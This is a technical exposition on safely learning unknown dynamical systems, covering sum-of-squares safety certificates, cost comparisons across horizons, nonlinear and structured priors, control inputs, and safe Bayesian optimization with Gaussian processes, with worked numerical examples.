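An example from Ahmadi and colleagues shows the difference. Both diagonal entries of a $2 \times 2$ matrix are 0.5, and the other two are nonnegative with a known sum. (The paper gives the sum as 9/5, but this would allow unstable matrices. A sum of 4/5 fits its description of the example.) With a sum of 4/5, every possible matrix is stable. But a system that alternates between

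$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

can grow by about 8% every two steps, so no single ellipsoid works for both.

Ahmadi and colleagues therefore let the ellipsoid depend on the matrix. They replace $Q$ by $Q(A)$, whose entries are polynomials in the entries of $A$, and keep a single start $x$ for all matrices. In the example, $Q(A) = I + AA^{\mathsf T}$ works once we scale it down to fit inside $S$. It gives

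$$Q(A) - AQ(A)A^{\mathsf T} = I - A^2(A^2)^{\mathsf T},$$

which is positive definite because none of the possible matrices can lengthen a vector over two steps. More generally, they prove that the sum $I + AA^{\mathsf T} + A^2(A^2)^{\mathsf T} + \ldots$ works for any closed and bounded set of stable matrices, if it has enough terms.

The learner now has to make sure the three conditions hold for every $A$ in $U_k$. Each condition requires a matrix of polynomials to be positive semidefinite everywhere on a polyhedron.

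### Proving positivity with sums of squares

A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals $q_1^2 + \ldots + q_m^2$ for some polynomials $q_1, \ldots, q_m$. Such a polynomial can never be negative. To prove that a polynomial $p$ is nonnegative on the region where $g_1, \ldots, g_m$ are nonnegative, it is enough to find sums of squares $\sigma_0, \ldots, \sigma_m$ with

$$p = \sigma_0 + \sigma_1 g_1 + \ldots + \sigma_m g_m,$$

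because every term on the right is nonnegative in that region.

This solves the three-step example in which a constant multiplier failed. There the system multiplies a single number by $a$, which lies between 0 and 2, and the start is $1/8$. The learner needs $1 - a^3/8 \ge 0$, and

$$1 - \frac{a^3}{8} = \frac{(a+1)^2 + 3}{8}\,(2 - a).$$

The multiplier of $2 - a$ is now a sum of squares instead of a constant.

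A computer can search for such multipliers by semidefinite programming. A polynomial of degree 2 in $a$ is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $v^{\mathsf T}Gv$ for a positive semidefinite matrix $G$, where $v = (1, a)$. For the multiplier above,

$$G = \frac18\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For higher degrees, $v$ contains more powers and products of the variables.

Mihai Putinar showed in 1993 that, under a condition slightly stronger than boundedness, a proof of this form exists whenever $p$ is strictly positive on the region. Every bounded polyhedron satisfies that condition. Carsten Scherer and Camile Hol extended the theorem to matrices of polynomials in 2006.

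Ahmadi and colleagues combine this theorem with the ellipsoids. In each condition, they give every inequality that describes the prior knowledge a sum-of-squares multiplier, and every equation from an observed run a polynomial multiplier that may take either sign, as in the linear program for one step. Once the user fixes an even maximum degree $d$ for $Q$ and all multipliers, the search for the cheapest start becomes a semidefinite program.

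### What the approximation guarantees

For any $d$, every starting point that satisfies the program's constraints is safe forever, because the multipliers are a proof of safety for every matrix in $U_k$. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that if $U_k$ is bounded and contains only stable matrices, then for large enough $d$ these starting points form a set with some width in every direction.

The cheapest start in this set may not be the cheapest truly safe start, and raising $d$ does not always eliminate the difference. A start has to lie in a suitable ellipsoid for every possible matrix, and this requirement excluded $(1, 0.5)$ even when the matrix was known.

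The theorem also gives no bound on how large $d$ must be. In the example with the off-diagonal entries, the program has no solution for $d = 2$ because $I + AA^{\mathsf T}$ has degree 2 but $I - A^2(A^2)^{\mathsf T}$ has degree 4, and multipliers of degree 2 reach at most degree 3 when multiplied by a linear function. For $d = 4$, solving the program gives the largest safe set that this kind of ellipsoid allows. An outer estimate, based on ten steps for a sample of matrices, is not much larger.

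*On the Complexity of Matrix Putinar's Positivstellensätz* (Huang, 2024) proves the first general bounds on the degree for matrices of polynomials. The bounds grow like $r^{7\eta + 3}$, where $r$ is the ratio of the size of the polynomial matrix to its smallest eigenvalue on the region. The exponent $\eta$ depends on how fast the constraint violation grows as a point moves away from the region, and Huang's general estimate of $\eta$ grows exponentially with the number of variables.

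For ordinary polynomials on a polyhedron, $\eta$ is 1, but the bound still grows like the tenth power of the ratio, so a ratio of 10 contributes a factor of ten billion. The bound also contains an unspecified constant. As the matrices in $U_k$ get closer to instability, the smallest eigenvalue can approach zero, which sends the bound to infinity.

The learner can start with $d = 2$ and raise it until the program has a solution. Ahmadi reports that low degrees often work well in control, and gives the example of a humanoid robot model with 30 states that balances on one foot. But the polynomials in such applications depend on the states, while here they depend on the unknown entries of $A$, of which a system with 30 states would have 900.

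### How the program grows

The largest matrices in the program come from the condition that the ellipsoid contains the start. With $N$ unknown entries in $A$, their order is

$$(n+1)\binom{N + d/2}{d/2}.$$

Without further prior knowledge, $N = n^2$:

| State variables | $d = 2$ | $d = 4$ | $d = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 45 | 105 |
| 4 | 85 | 765 | 4,845 |
| 10 | 1,111 | 56,661 | 1,945,361 |

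For comparison, the largest matrices in the two-step program have order 17 for four state variables and 101 for ten. The infinite-horizon program is formally tractable because, for any fixed $d$, its size grows polynomially with $n$. However, a symmetric matrix of order 765 has about 293,000 free entries. With upper and lower bounds on all 16 entries of $A$, the program has 33 such matrices, or nearly ten million unknowns for this condition alone. Ahmadi and colleagues give two numerical examples for the infinite horizon, each with only two state variables.

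A learner that knows most of the matrix can substitute the known entries first. With ten state variables and three unknown entries, this reduces the order for $d = 4$ from 56,661 to 110.

### Learning from a single run

A run from $x$ shows the states $Ax, A^2x, \ldots, A^nx$, which give the equation

$$A\,[x, Ax, \ldots, A^{n-1}x] = [Ax, A^2x, \ldots, A^nx].$$

If the $n$ columns on the left are linearly independent, the learner can invert the matrix they form and obtain $A$. One run of $n$ steps replaces the $n$ runs of one step or $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ runs of two steps that the learner needed before. If the data are exact, a longer run reveals nothing new, because every later state is a linear combination of the first $n$ by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, and the learner can already predict the state that follows it.

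As with two-step runs, a single run is not enough for some exceptional matrices, such as $0.9I$. For almost any other matrix, a single run from a random starting point in a safe set with width in every direction determines $A$ with probability 1.

The cheapest start may again be uninformative, so the learner can mix a small random component into it, as in Algorithm 3.

Learning from one run is more sensitive to measurement errors because the state of a stable system shrinks toward zero. With ten state variables and a spectral radius of 0.5, the last state on the left of the equation is typically several hundred times smaller than the first, so the same sensor error is far larger relative to it. Ahmadi and colleagues can still guarantee safety if the learner has a bound on the measurement errors, and they note that observing more than $n$ steps may then help. They do not extend the infinite-step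 guarantee to disturbances that act on the system itself.

### What permanent safety costs

To compare the three horizons, Ahmadi and colleagues use a system with two state variables. The learner knows that the true matrix lies within Frobenius distance 0.1 of a best guess:

$$A_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_\star = \begin{bmatrix} 1.05 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

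The safety region is the triangle with $x_1 \ge -1$, $x_2 \ge -1$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, and a query costs $3 - x_1$. The comparison is repeated 100 times with random true matrices from the same uncertainty set and random cost vectors of length 1.

| Horizon | Runs | Total cost in the example | Average of 100 instances | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 3.1489 | 3.5324 | 0.5907 |
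| Two steps | 1 | 1.9252 | 1.9484 | 0.1963 |
| Infinite | 1 | 2.0080 | 2.0246 | 0.1746 |

One-step learning is the most expensive because it pays for two set-ups, so the result depends on the fixed charge of 3 in the cost. With a fixed charge of $F$, the totals in the example are:

- $2F - 2.8511$ for one-step learning
- $F - 1.0748$ for two-step learning
- $F - 0.9920$ for infinite-step learning

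The safety region includes the corner $(2, -1)$, where a query costs $F - 2$, so $F$ must be at least 2 to keep costs from being negative. One-step learning would be cheaper than two-step learning only if $F$ were below about 1.78, and cheaper than infinite-step learning only if $F$ were below about 1.86. At $F = 2$, one-step learning is the most expensive, with a total cost of 1.1489, compared with 0.9252 for two-step learning and 1.0080 for infinite-step learning.

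Replacing the greedy rule with another one-step plan could barely lower the total cost. The first safe set limits $x_1$ to about 1.36, and the true one-step safe set limits it to 1.5, so any one-step plan costs at least about $2F - 2.86$, which is only 0.01 less than the greedy total.

In the random instances, the smallest charge that keeps all costs nonnegative depends on the cost vector and averages about 1.63. If the published averages also include a charge of 3 per query, one-step learning would have a lower average cost than two-step learning only for charges below about 1.42. Two-step learning would therefore still have the lower average cost, though one-step learning may cost less in individual instances.

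Even with nonnegative costs, shorter runs can be cheaper. In the example that introduced two-step safety, two one-step runs were cheaper than one two-step run because the prior knowledge was much looser. Here the learner begins with a good estimate of the matrix, so lengthening the horizon excludes fewer starts than it did there.

With two state variables, two-step learning never costs more than infinite-step learning, apart from the small cost of the random component. Both usually need one run, and every start that is safe forever is also safe for two steps. In the example, permanent safety adds 0.083 to the cost, whatever the fixed charge. With four state variables, a two-step learner needs at least two runs if the true matrix lies in the interior of the uncertainty set, while an infinite-step learner usually needs only one. A high enough fixed charge would then make infinite-step learning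 the cheapest of the three, if the learner can solve the much larger semidefinite program.

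## Nonlinear systems, special prior knowledge and control inputs

A spring that stiffens as it stretches, or friction that grows with speed, makes a system nonlinear, and the methods for linear systems then lose their guarantees. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore add an unknown nonlinear part $g$ to the law of motion:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + g(x_t).$$

The learner still knows some linear inequalities on $A$. About $g$ it knows only a limit on its size:

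$$\lVert g(x)\rVert_\infty \le \gamma \lVert x\rVert_p^d \quad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

The left side is the largest coordinate of $g(x)$ in absolute value. On the right, $\lVert x\rVert_p$ is the $p$-norm of the state, which is its ordinary length for $p = 2$ and its largest coordinate in absolute value for $p = \infty$. The power $d$ is a whole number that controls how fast the nonlinear part may grow away from the origin. With $d = 0$ the limit is the same everywhere, so any law of motion that is bounded on $S$ fits the model if $\gamma$ is large enough, but a large $\gamma$ may leave no safe start.

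### Splitting the worst case

The next state must respect every facet $h_i^{\mathsf T}x \le b_i$ for every $A$ and $g$ that fit the data. For a start the learner has not tried before, the worst case is the sum of two separate worst cases:

$$\max_{A} h_i^{\mathsf T} A x + \gamma \lVert h_i\rVert_1 \lVert x\rVert_p^d \le b_i.$$

The second term is the most that $g$ can contribute, reached when every coordinate of $g(x)$ has its largest allowed size and the same sign as the matching entry of $h_i$. The first term is a linear program in $A$, and taking its dual replaces $A$ with multipliers, as before. After a run from $x_\ell$ to $y_\ell$, the learner no longer knows $Ax_\ell$ exactly, only that each of its coordinates is within $\gamma\lVert x_\ell\rVert_p^d$ of the matching coordinate of $y_\ell$. The learner can therefore reuse the program for bounded disturbances, with $\gamma\lVert x_\ell\rVert_p^d$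 as the error bound for run $\ell$.

Only $\lVert x\rVert_p^d$ is new, and one extra variable $\tau \ge \lVert x\rVert_p^d$ can represent it in all the facets. For $p = 2$ and $d = 2$, this is the second-order cone constraint

$$\lVert (2x,\; \tau - 1)\rVert \le \tau + 1.$$

Other powers and other rational values of $p$ may need several such constraints. The problem is then a second-order cone program, as Ahmadi and colleagues first showed in 2020. It is a linear program if $d = 0$, or if $d = 1$ and $p$ is 1 or $\infty$. Bounded disturbances and measurement errors only widen the error bounds, so the program remains exact with either or both.

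### Why the split is exact

Suppose the state is a single number that must stay between −1 and 1, $a$ lies between −2 and 2, and $|g(x)|$ is at most 0.1. The safe starts are those with $2|x| + 0.1 \le 1$, so the learner can start at 0.45. If the system moves to 0.4, then $0.45a$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

The model does not require $g$ to be continuous, so at a new start $g$ can still take its worst value, whatever value $g$ took at 0.45. The worst $a$ and the worst $g(x)$ can therefore occur together, and the sum of the two terms is the true worst case. They cannot occur together at 0.45 itself, where the split would allow a next state of up to $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$ but the learner already knows that the next state is 0.4.

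For this reason, the theorem describes the safe set as the solutions of the program together with all the starts already queried. A start that satisfied the program when the learner chose it still satisfies it later, because the set of possible matrices has only shrunk. Including the queried starts therefore matters mainly for runs that the learner did not choose, such as old records of the machine.

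Exactness also depends on how much the learner assumes about $g$. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) assumes a limit on how fast the dynamics change between nearby states. It uses this limit to build safe sets from recorded states, inputs and velocities, and to design safe experiments that enlarge those sets. In the one-number example, suppose that changing the starting state changes the next state by at most 2.1 times as much. From 0.5, the system must then land between 0.295 and 0.505. Without this assumption, it could land anywhere between about 0.23 and 0.66.

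### Where to start the system to learn the linear part

A run from $x$ determines $a$ to within $\gamma|x|^{d-1}$. The best place for a query therefore depends on the power $d$. For $\gamma = 0.1$:

| Power $d$ | Error in $a$ after a run from 0.4 | Error in $a$ after a run from 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

With $d = 2$, the nonlinear part shrinks so quickly near the origin that starting very close to the origin lets us determine $a$ almost perfectly if the sensor is perfect. With random noise, the noise drowns out the response from such a small start.

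*Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems under Initialization Constraints with Finite Data* (2025) studies this trade-off when the experimenter may choose states and inputs only within a given region. If that region is open and contains the origin, the error after $N$ experiments falls at least as fast as $N^{-1/4}$. A rough calculation gives the same rate. If experiments start at distance $r$ from the origin, the nonlinear part causes an error proportional to $r$ and the noise causes one proportional to $1/(r\sqrt N)$. These balance at $r = N^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many experiments. If the region is convex but excludes the origin, the error can still become small, provided the region is not too far from the origin.

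### Thirty safe queries

Ahmadi and colleagues tested their program on a system with four state variables, each of which must stay between −1 and 1. The true matrix is the one from the box example, but the learner knows only that its entries lie between −4 and 8. The true nonlinear part is

$$g_\star(x) = 0.05\,\bigl(x_2^2 - x_3x_4,\; \sqrt{x_1^4 + x_3^4},\; x_3\sin^2 x_1,\; \sin^2 x_2\bigr),$$

and the learner knows that none of its coordinates exceeds 0.1 in size. Since this limit is constant, the program is linear, so the experiment does not test the second-order cone constraints.

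In each of 30 rounds, they minimised a new random linear function over the safe set instead of a fixed query cost. They then compared the final safe set with that of a learner that knows $A$ but still has only the limit on $g$. However much data the original learner collects, its safe set cannot extend beyond the one for known $A$. The table gives the largest safe start along each coordinate axis, calculated by hand.

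| Axis | Before any query | If the learner knew $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1125 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.1125 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1125 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.1125 | 0.45 |

After 30 queries, the safe set comes close to this limit in a plot of the first two coordinates, though Ahmadi and colleagues give no number for the remaining gap. The gap can never close completely, because $g_\star$ stays strictly below its limit at every start in the larger set, so a matrix slightly different from the true one would still fit all the observations. The limit itself leaves out some safe starts, because the learner cannot exclude a worse $g$ at a start it has not tried. Along the first axis, the true system is safe up to about 0.494.

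The experiment's results do not include the cost of these exploratory queries. A tiny mixing share, which was enough for a linear system, would not help much here. If a query has a component of only 0.01 in a new direction, a nonlinear part of up to 0.1 leaves an uncertainty of about $0.1/0.01 = 10$ in each entry of the matching column. The learner therefore has to move a substantial distance in the new direction and incur the cost of doing so.

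As with measurement errors, repeating queries in a direction already tried can still be useful. In the one-number example, suppose the true system is $0.8x$ and starting at $x$ costs $1 - x$. Under the greedy rule, the learner starts at 0.45, then about 0.88, then about 0.98, and each run narrows the range for $a$. With several state variables, however, a fixed cost can still keep the learner from querying some directions at all.

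### Fitting a model to eight points

A safe set does not predict where the system will go, so Ahmadi and colleagues also fitted a model, a matrix plus a quadratic function, to the first eight observations. They fitted it once by ordinary least squares and once with the prior knowledge imposed. In the second fit, the matrix had to stay within its bounds and fit each observation to within 0.1, and sums of squares guaranteed that the quadratic part stayed within its limit on all of $S$.

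On 1,000 random test states in $S$, the root-mean-square error was 0.2567 for the model without the prior knowledge and 0.0851 for the model with it. Both errors are small compared with the typical length of the true next state, which is about 4.8.

The unconstrained fit is a weak baseline, though. Each coordinate of the next state has 14 coefficients, four linear and ten quadratic, and eight observations cannot determine them all. Ordinary least squares therefore normally has infinitely many perfect fits, and the solver determines which one it returns.

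The better model has not learned the nonlinear part well either. A model with the true matrix and no nonlinear part would have an error of only about 0.047, by direct calculation from $g_\star$. Prior knowledge clearly improved the predictions, but this is only one example, and eight points were too few to show whether the method can recover $g$.

The learner could do better if it knew the form of the nonlinearity. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) assumes a known list of nonlinear functions $\varphi(x)$ with unknown coefficients, so that without control inputs the law of motion is $A_1x + A_2\varphi(x)$. The paper uses recorded data to find a controller that keeps the state in a prescribed polytope. With such a list, a learner that chooses starts could recover the nonlinear part exactly from enough independent observations, if there is no noise. Checking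 whether a given start is safe would still take only linear programs, since the next state is linear in the unknown coefficients. Finding the cheapest start would be harder, because $\varphi(x)$ would appear in the constraints and the safe set might no longer be convex.

### Nonlinear systems that must stay safe forever

For an unlimited horizon, Ahmadi and colleagues require that $\lVert g(x)\rVert \le \gamma\lVert x\rVert$ in ordinary length, and that every possible $A$ be stable. For any state other than the origin, they write

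$$g(x) = Bx, \qquad B = \frac{g(x)\,x^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix $B$ stretches no vector by a factor of more than $\gamma$. A step of the nonlinear system is therefore a multiplication by $A + B$, where $A$ stays fixed but $B$ may change from step to step. As in the linear case, the learner looks for an ellipsoid inside $S$ that contains the start. The matrix $Q(A)$ that describes the ellipsoid may depend on $A$, but it has to work for every $B$ at once. This is guaranteed if some $\lambda \ge 0$ makes the following matrix positive semidefinite:

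$$\begin{bmatrix} Q - AQA^{\mathsf T} - \lambda\gamma^2 I & -AQ \\ -QA^{\mathsf T} & \lambda I - Q \end{bmatrix}.$$

With one state variable, the condition reduces to $|a| + \gamma \le 1$, which is exactly what safety requires. In general, the learner again uses sums of squares to prove the condition for all possible $A$, which gives a semidefinite program. The matrix in this program has $2n$ rows, twice as many as for a linear system.

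Every start the program accepts is safe forever, even if the learner has only bounds on the measurement errors. The set of accepted starts also has some width in every direction if the set of possible matrices is bounded, $\gamma$ is below a threshold that depends on that set of matrices, and the polynomials have a high enough degree. Unlike in the linear case, watching a run for more than $n$ steps can be useful, since each further step may exclude more matrices.

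The test of this method has two state variables and uses the earlier example in which both diagonal entries of $A$ are 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries have a known sum. One possible matrix in the test has 0.45 in both off-diagonal positions, so the sum must be 9/10, not the 9/5 given in the paper or the 4/5 given in the linear case above. The argument in the linear case also works for 9/10.

With polynomials of degree 4, the program certifies a set of nonzero width for $\gamma = 0$, 0.02 and 0.04. For $\gamma = 0.06$ it has no solution and only the origin remains, which is correct. With the matrix that has the two entries of 0.45, and $g(x) = 0.055x$, a state in the direction $(1, 1)$ grows by 0.5% per step and eventually leaves $S$, so only initial states on the line $x_1 = -x_2$ are safe. A slightly different $g$ tilts this line, so only the origin is safe for both choices of $g$.

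The same argument applies to every $\gamma$ above 0.05. The test is less informative for $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.04$. Ahmadi and colleagues compare the certified sets with a single outer estimate that ignores the nonlinear part, so readers cannot tell how much of the shrinkage is real rather than a result of the method's conservatism.

### Sparse, low-rank and permutation matrices

Polyhedra and ellipsoids cannot express every kind of prior knowledge. An engineer may know that few parts of a machine affect each other, but not which ones. The set of matrices with few nonzero entries is not convex. For one-step safety this does not matter, because the next state is linear in $A$, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The one-step safe set is therefore tractable whenever the convex hull has a manageable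 conic description. Ahmadi and colleagues work out three cases:

| Prior knowledge | Convex hull | Program | Largest value of $h^{\mathsf T}Ax$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $k$ nonzero entries, none larger than $M$ in size | No entry larger than $M$ in size, absolute values add up to at most $Mk$ | Linear | $M$ times the sum of the $k$ largest products of an entry of $h$ and an entry of $x$, in absolute value |
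| Rank at most $k$, no vector stretched by more than $M$ | No singular value above $M$, singular values add up to at most $Mk$ | Semidefinite | $M\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$ |
| $A$ only reorders the coordinates | Nonnegative matrices whose rows and columns each add up to 1 | Linear | Sum of the products after sorting $h$ and $x$ in the same order |

The last column follows from the convex hulls and shows how much each kind of knowledge enlarges the first safe set. Suppose the safety region is the four-dimensional box and every entry of $A$ has absolute value at most 4. If at most two entries are nonzero, the start $(1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8)$ is safe. Without that knowledge, each coordinate could be only $1/16$. But if up to four of the 16 entries may be nonzero, they could all be in the same row, so the knowledge does not enlarge the first safe set.

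Limiting the matrix's rank to $k$ does not enlarge the first safe set for any $k$, because the worst-case matrix already has rank one. The semidefinite program therefore reduces to one limit on the length of $x$ for each facet.

The permutation case shows the benefit of the convex hull most clearly. There are more than 3.6 million ways to reorder ten coordinates, but with 20 facets the linear program has only 410 variables. Since repeated reordering is again a reordering, the same program guarantees safety at every future step. It also does so in the low-rank case if $M \le 1$. If all ten coordinates of the start are different, a single run reveals the permutation, but the cheapest start may have equal coordinates and leave the permutation uncertain.

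These results describe the safe set before the first query. After a query, the convex hull of the matrices that fit the data can be smaller than the part of the original hull that fits the data, so a learner that keeps using the original hull stays safe but can reject safe queries. For example, suppose a $2 \times 2$ matrix has at most one nonzero entry, of size at most 4, and the system moves from $(0.25, 0.25)$ to $(0.5, 0)$. The first row is then either $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 2)$, and the start $(0.5, -0.5)$ is safe in both cases. The learner would still reject this start, because the original hull also contains a matrix with first row $(3, -1)$ that fits the observation and would send the start to a first coordinate of 2, which is unsafe.

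### Choosing a control input as well

When the machine has a control input $u$, the law of motion becomes

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$$

with two unknown matrices. A query is now a pair of a start and an input. Ahmadi and colleagues call a start safe if some allowed input keeps the next state in $S$ for every pair $(A, B)$ that fits the data. The learner has to choose this input before it sees the response, so the same input must work for all these pairs.

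For one step, the theory for systems without inputs carries over. If the limits on the input and the prior knowledge of $B$ are also linear inequalities, a linear program finds the pair with the lowest combined cost. To decide whether safe learning is possible, the learner treats $(x, u)$ as one long state and runs Algorithm 1 on the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}.$$

With $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, $n + m$ queries are enough whenever safe learning is possible.

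An input can make a cheaper start safe. Let the state be a single number between −1 and 1, and let the next state be $ax + bu$, with $a$ between 1 and 2, $b$ between 0.5 and 1, and $u$ between −1 and 1. Without an input, the largest safe start is 0.5. With $u = -1$, the next state is at most $2x - 0.5$, so the learner can start at 0.75. If a start costs $1 - x$ and the input costs 0.2 per unit, the total falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the input costs more than 0.25 per unit, the learner should not use it. One run gives only one equation for the two unknowns $a$ and $b$, so the learner needs a second query.

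Ahmadi and colleagues leave longer horizons with inputs to future work. After two steps, the state is

$$A^2x + ABu_0 + Bu_1,$$

which multiplies the two unknown matrices. The operator could also choose $u_1$ after seeing the first response, so the learner would have to search for a rule instead of a fixed pair of inputs.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* handles long runs of nonlinear systems with inputs, but it addresses a different problem. Its agent measures wherever its uncertainty about the dynamics exceeds a threshold, regardless of price, which is almost the reverse of the greedy rule.

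### Continuous time

Many physical laws describe how a state changes at every instant, for example $\dot x = Ax$, where $\dot x$ is the state's rate of change. Ahmadi and colleagues expect their framework to extend to such continuous-time systems, but they leave this to future research and prove no results about them.

In continuous time, only finite and infinite horizons would need separate treatment, because running $\dot x = Ax$ for a time $T$ has the same effect as running $\dot x = TAx$ for one unit of time. The finite case is still not easy, since the final state, $e^{TA}x$, is neither linear nor quadratic in $A$. For example, if a single state variable must stay between −1 and 1 and its rate $a$ is between −2 and 2, the starting points that are safe for one unit of time are those of size at most $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135.

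Learning, however, would become too easy. For almost every linear system and starting state, a perfect recording of an arbitrarily short piece of the run gives $x$, $Ax$, $A^2x$ and so on, which determine $A$. Choosing a sequence of queries is therefore an interesting problem only if the learner sees the state at separate moments.

The system must also stay safe between measurements. Suppose the state rotates by 90 degrees around the origin from one measurement to the next, and both coordinates must stay between −1 and 1. If the state starts at $(0.9, 0.9)$, every measured state is inside the square, but halfway between measurements the state is outside it, on an axis about 1.27 from the origin. A one-step guarantee for the discrete-time system would not rule this out. In continuous time, an unsafe trajectory has to cross the boundary of the safe region, so Ahmadi and colleagues expect the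 analysis to focus on the system's behavior at that boundary.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* already handles continuous-time systems observed at discrete times. Its method learns a model of the dynamics, the probability that a control keeps the system in the safe region, and the probability that the system returns to its initial distribution of states. The last probability matters because the system must return before the next experiment can begin.

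## When the safety limit is an unknown function, and when information has a price

Every method so far needs a description of the safety region in advance. A Mars rover may have an exact model of its own motion but no map of the dangerous slopes. In such problems, a point $x$ is safe if $q(x) \ge 0$, where $q$ is an unknown function, and a query is a noisy measurement of $q$ at a chosen point. As before, the learner needs some prior knowledge, in this case a safe seed (at least one point known to be safe) and some limit on how irregular $q$ can be. Without that limit, a measurement at one point would give no information about the points next to it.

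### Growing a safe set from one measurement

The usual model for $q$ is a Gaussian process, in which the values of $q$ at any finite list of points have a joint normal distribution. Before any data, every value has mean 0, and a function $k(x, x')$, the kernel, gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. Suppose the learner has readings $y$ from several points, with noise of standard deviation $\nu$. The value at $x$ is then normal with mean and variance

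$$\mu(x) = k_x^{\mathsf T}(K + \nu^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\mathsf T}(K + \nu^2 I)^{-1}k_x.$$

The matrix $K$ holds the covariances among the measured points, and the vector $k_x$ holds those between $x$ and the measured points. The learner then forms a lower and an upper confidence bound,

$$l(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x), \qquad u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x),$$

where $\beta$ sets the width of the margin. The safe set consists of all points with $l(x) \ge 0$, together with the points that qualified in earlier rounds.

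For example, let the points lie on a line, with $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$. The safe seed is 0, and the first reading there is 2.

| Point | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 |

The safe set runs from −0.82 to 0.82. Under the model, the point 1 has only a 7% chance of being unsafe, but the learner is not yet allowed to query it. If the learner queries 0.8 next and observes a value of 1.5, the safe set extends to 1.36 on the right. If it observes 0.5 instead, the safe set extends only to about 0.93.

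Some methods also use a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much $q$ can change per unit of distance. With $L = 2$, the lower bound of 1.78 at 0 shows that every point within 0.89 of 0 is safe.

### High probability and certainty

With $\beta = 2$, the model gives a point on the edge of the safe set a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and a learner that keeps querying at the edge takes such a chance again and again. The theory therefore uses a larger $\beta$ that covers all points and all rounds at once. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use

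$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\bigl(\ln(e/\delta) + \gamma_n\bigr)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability of any failure, $R$ reflects the size of the noise, and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements can give about the function. The number $B$ is an upper limit on the function's norm, which grows with its size and roughness as measured by the kernel. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $B = 3$, the factor in the example is about 3.5, and the first safe set shrinks to the interval from −0.52 to 0.52. With $B = 6$, it shrinks further, to the interval from −0.28 to 0.28.

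The 5% applies to the whole sequence of queries, so the risk does not build up from run to run. But someone has to supply $B$, and if it is too small, the computed safe set may contain unsafe points, as it could for a linear system when the initial uncertainty set left out the true matrix.

In a linear system with known error bounds, a query had to be safe for every system consistent with the data. Normally distributed noise rules out that guarantee. A reading of 2 could come from a point where $q$ is −1, however unlikely that is, so no finite margin gives certainty.

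The learner can avoid risk even when the function is unknown, as long as the error in its readings is bounded. Suppose no reading is ever wrong by more than 0.2, and $L = 2$. If the reading at 0 is 2, then $q(0) \ge 1.8$, so every point within 0.9 of 0 is safe for every function that fits the data.

In this case the cheapest safe query is even easy to compute. Each measured point $z$ with a nonnegative lower bound $l(z)$ certifies a ball of radius $l(z)/L$. For a linear cost $c^{\mathsf T}x$, the cheapest point in that ball costs

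$$c^{\mathsf T}z - \frac{l(z)}{L}\lVert c\rVert,$$

and the learner takes the lowest of these values over all measured points, provided the balls lie within the range of points it may query. A union of balls is usually not convex, but a short list of balls causes no difficulty. The set where a Gaussian process has $l(x) \ge 0$ has no such simple description in general, so finding its cheapest point can require a nonconvex search.

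The learner can also give up the assumptions about $q$ and accept some unsafe queries. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, object that a user can rarely specify the norm of an unknown function. Their method adjusts its margins based on the results of past queries, and it keeps the fraction of unsafe queries below a chosen rate $\alpha$ whatever $q$ is. If the safety readings are noisy, this guarantee holds with a chosen probability.

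With $\alpha = 0.02$ and 100 queries, this allows two unsafe ones. That may be acceptable for a company that screens molecules for side effects, but not for a robot that a single crash would destroy. Setting $\alpha$ below 0.01 would allow no unsafe queries in 100. Without assumptions about $q$, the learner could then only repeat points already known to be safe.

### Which safe query to make

Early methods measure $q$ where the model's uncertainty is highest, either in the whole safe set or near its edge. Bottero and colleagues point out that uncertainty is only a proxy for the goal, which is to learn whether further points are safe. They choose the safe query $x$ that gives the most information about whether some point $z$ is safe, searching over $x$ and $z$ together.

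Suppose the model gives $z$ a 50% chance of being safe, so one bit of information would settle whether it is safe. A noise-free measurement at $x$ that has a correlation of about 0.71 with the value at $z$ gives 0.28 bits on average. A measurement that has no correlation with the value at $z$ gives none, even if it is taken at a far more uncertain point.

How informative a query is also depends on the noise at that point. Suppose two safe points each have a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at the first and 2 at the second. A rule based only on the points' standard deviations ranks them equally, but one reading reduces the first to 0.10 and the second only to 0.89. Bottero and colleagues' criterion accounts for this difference. It needs neither a grid of candidate points nor a Lipschitz constant, but it does not include query cost.

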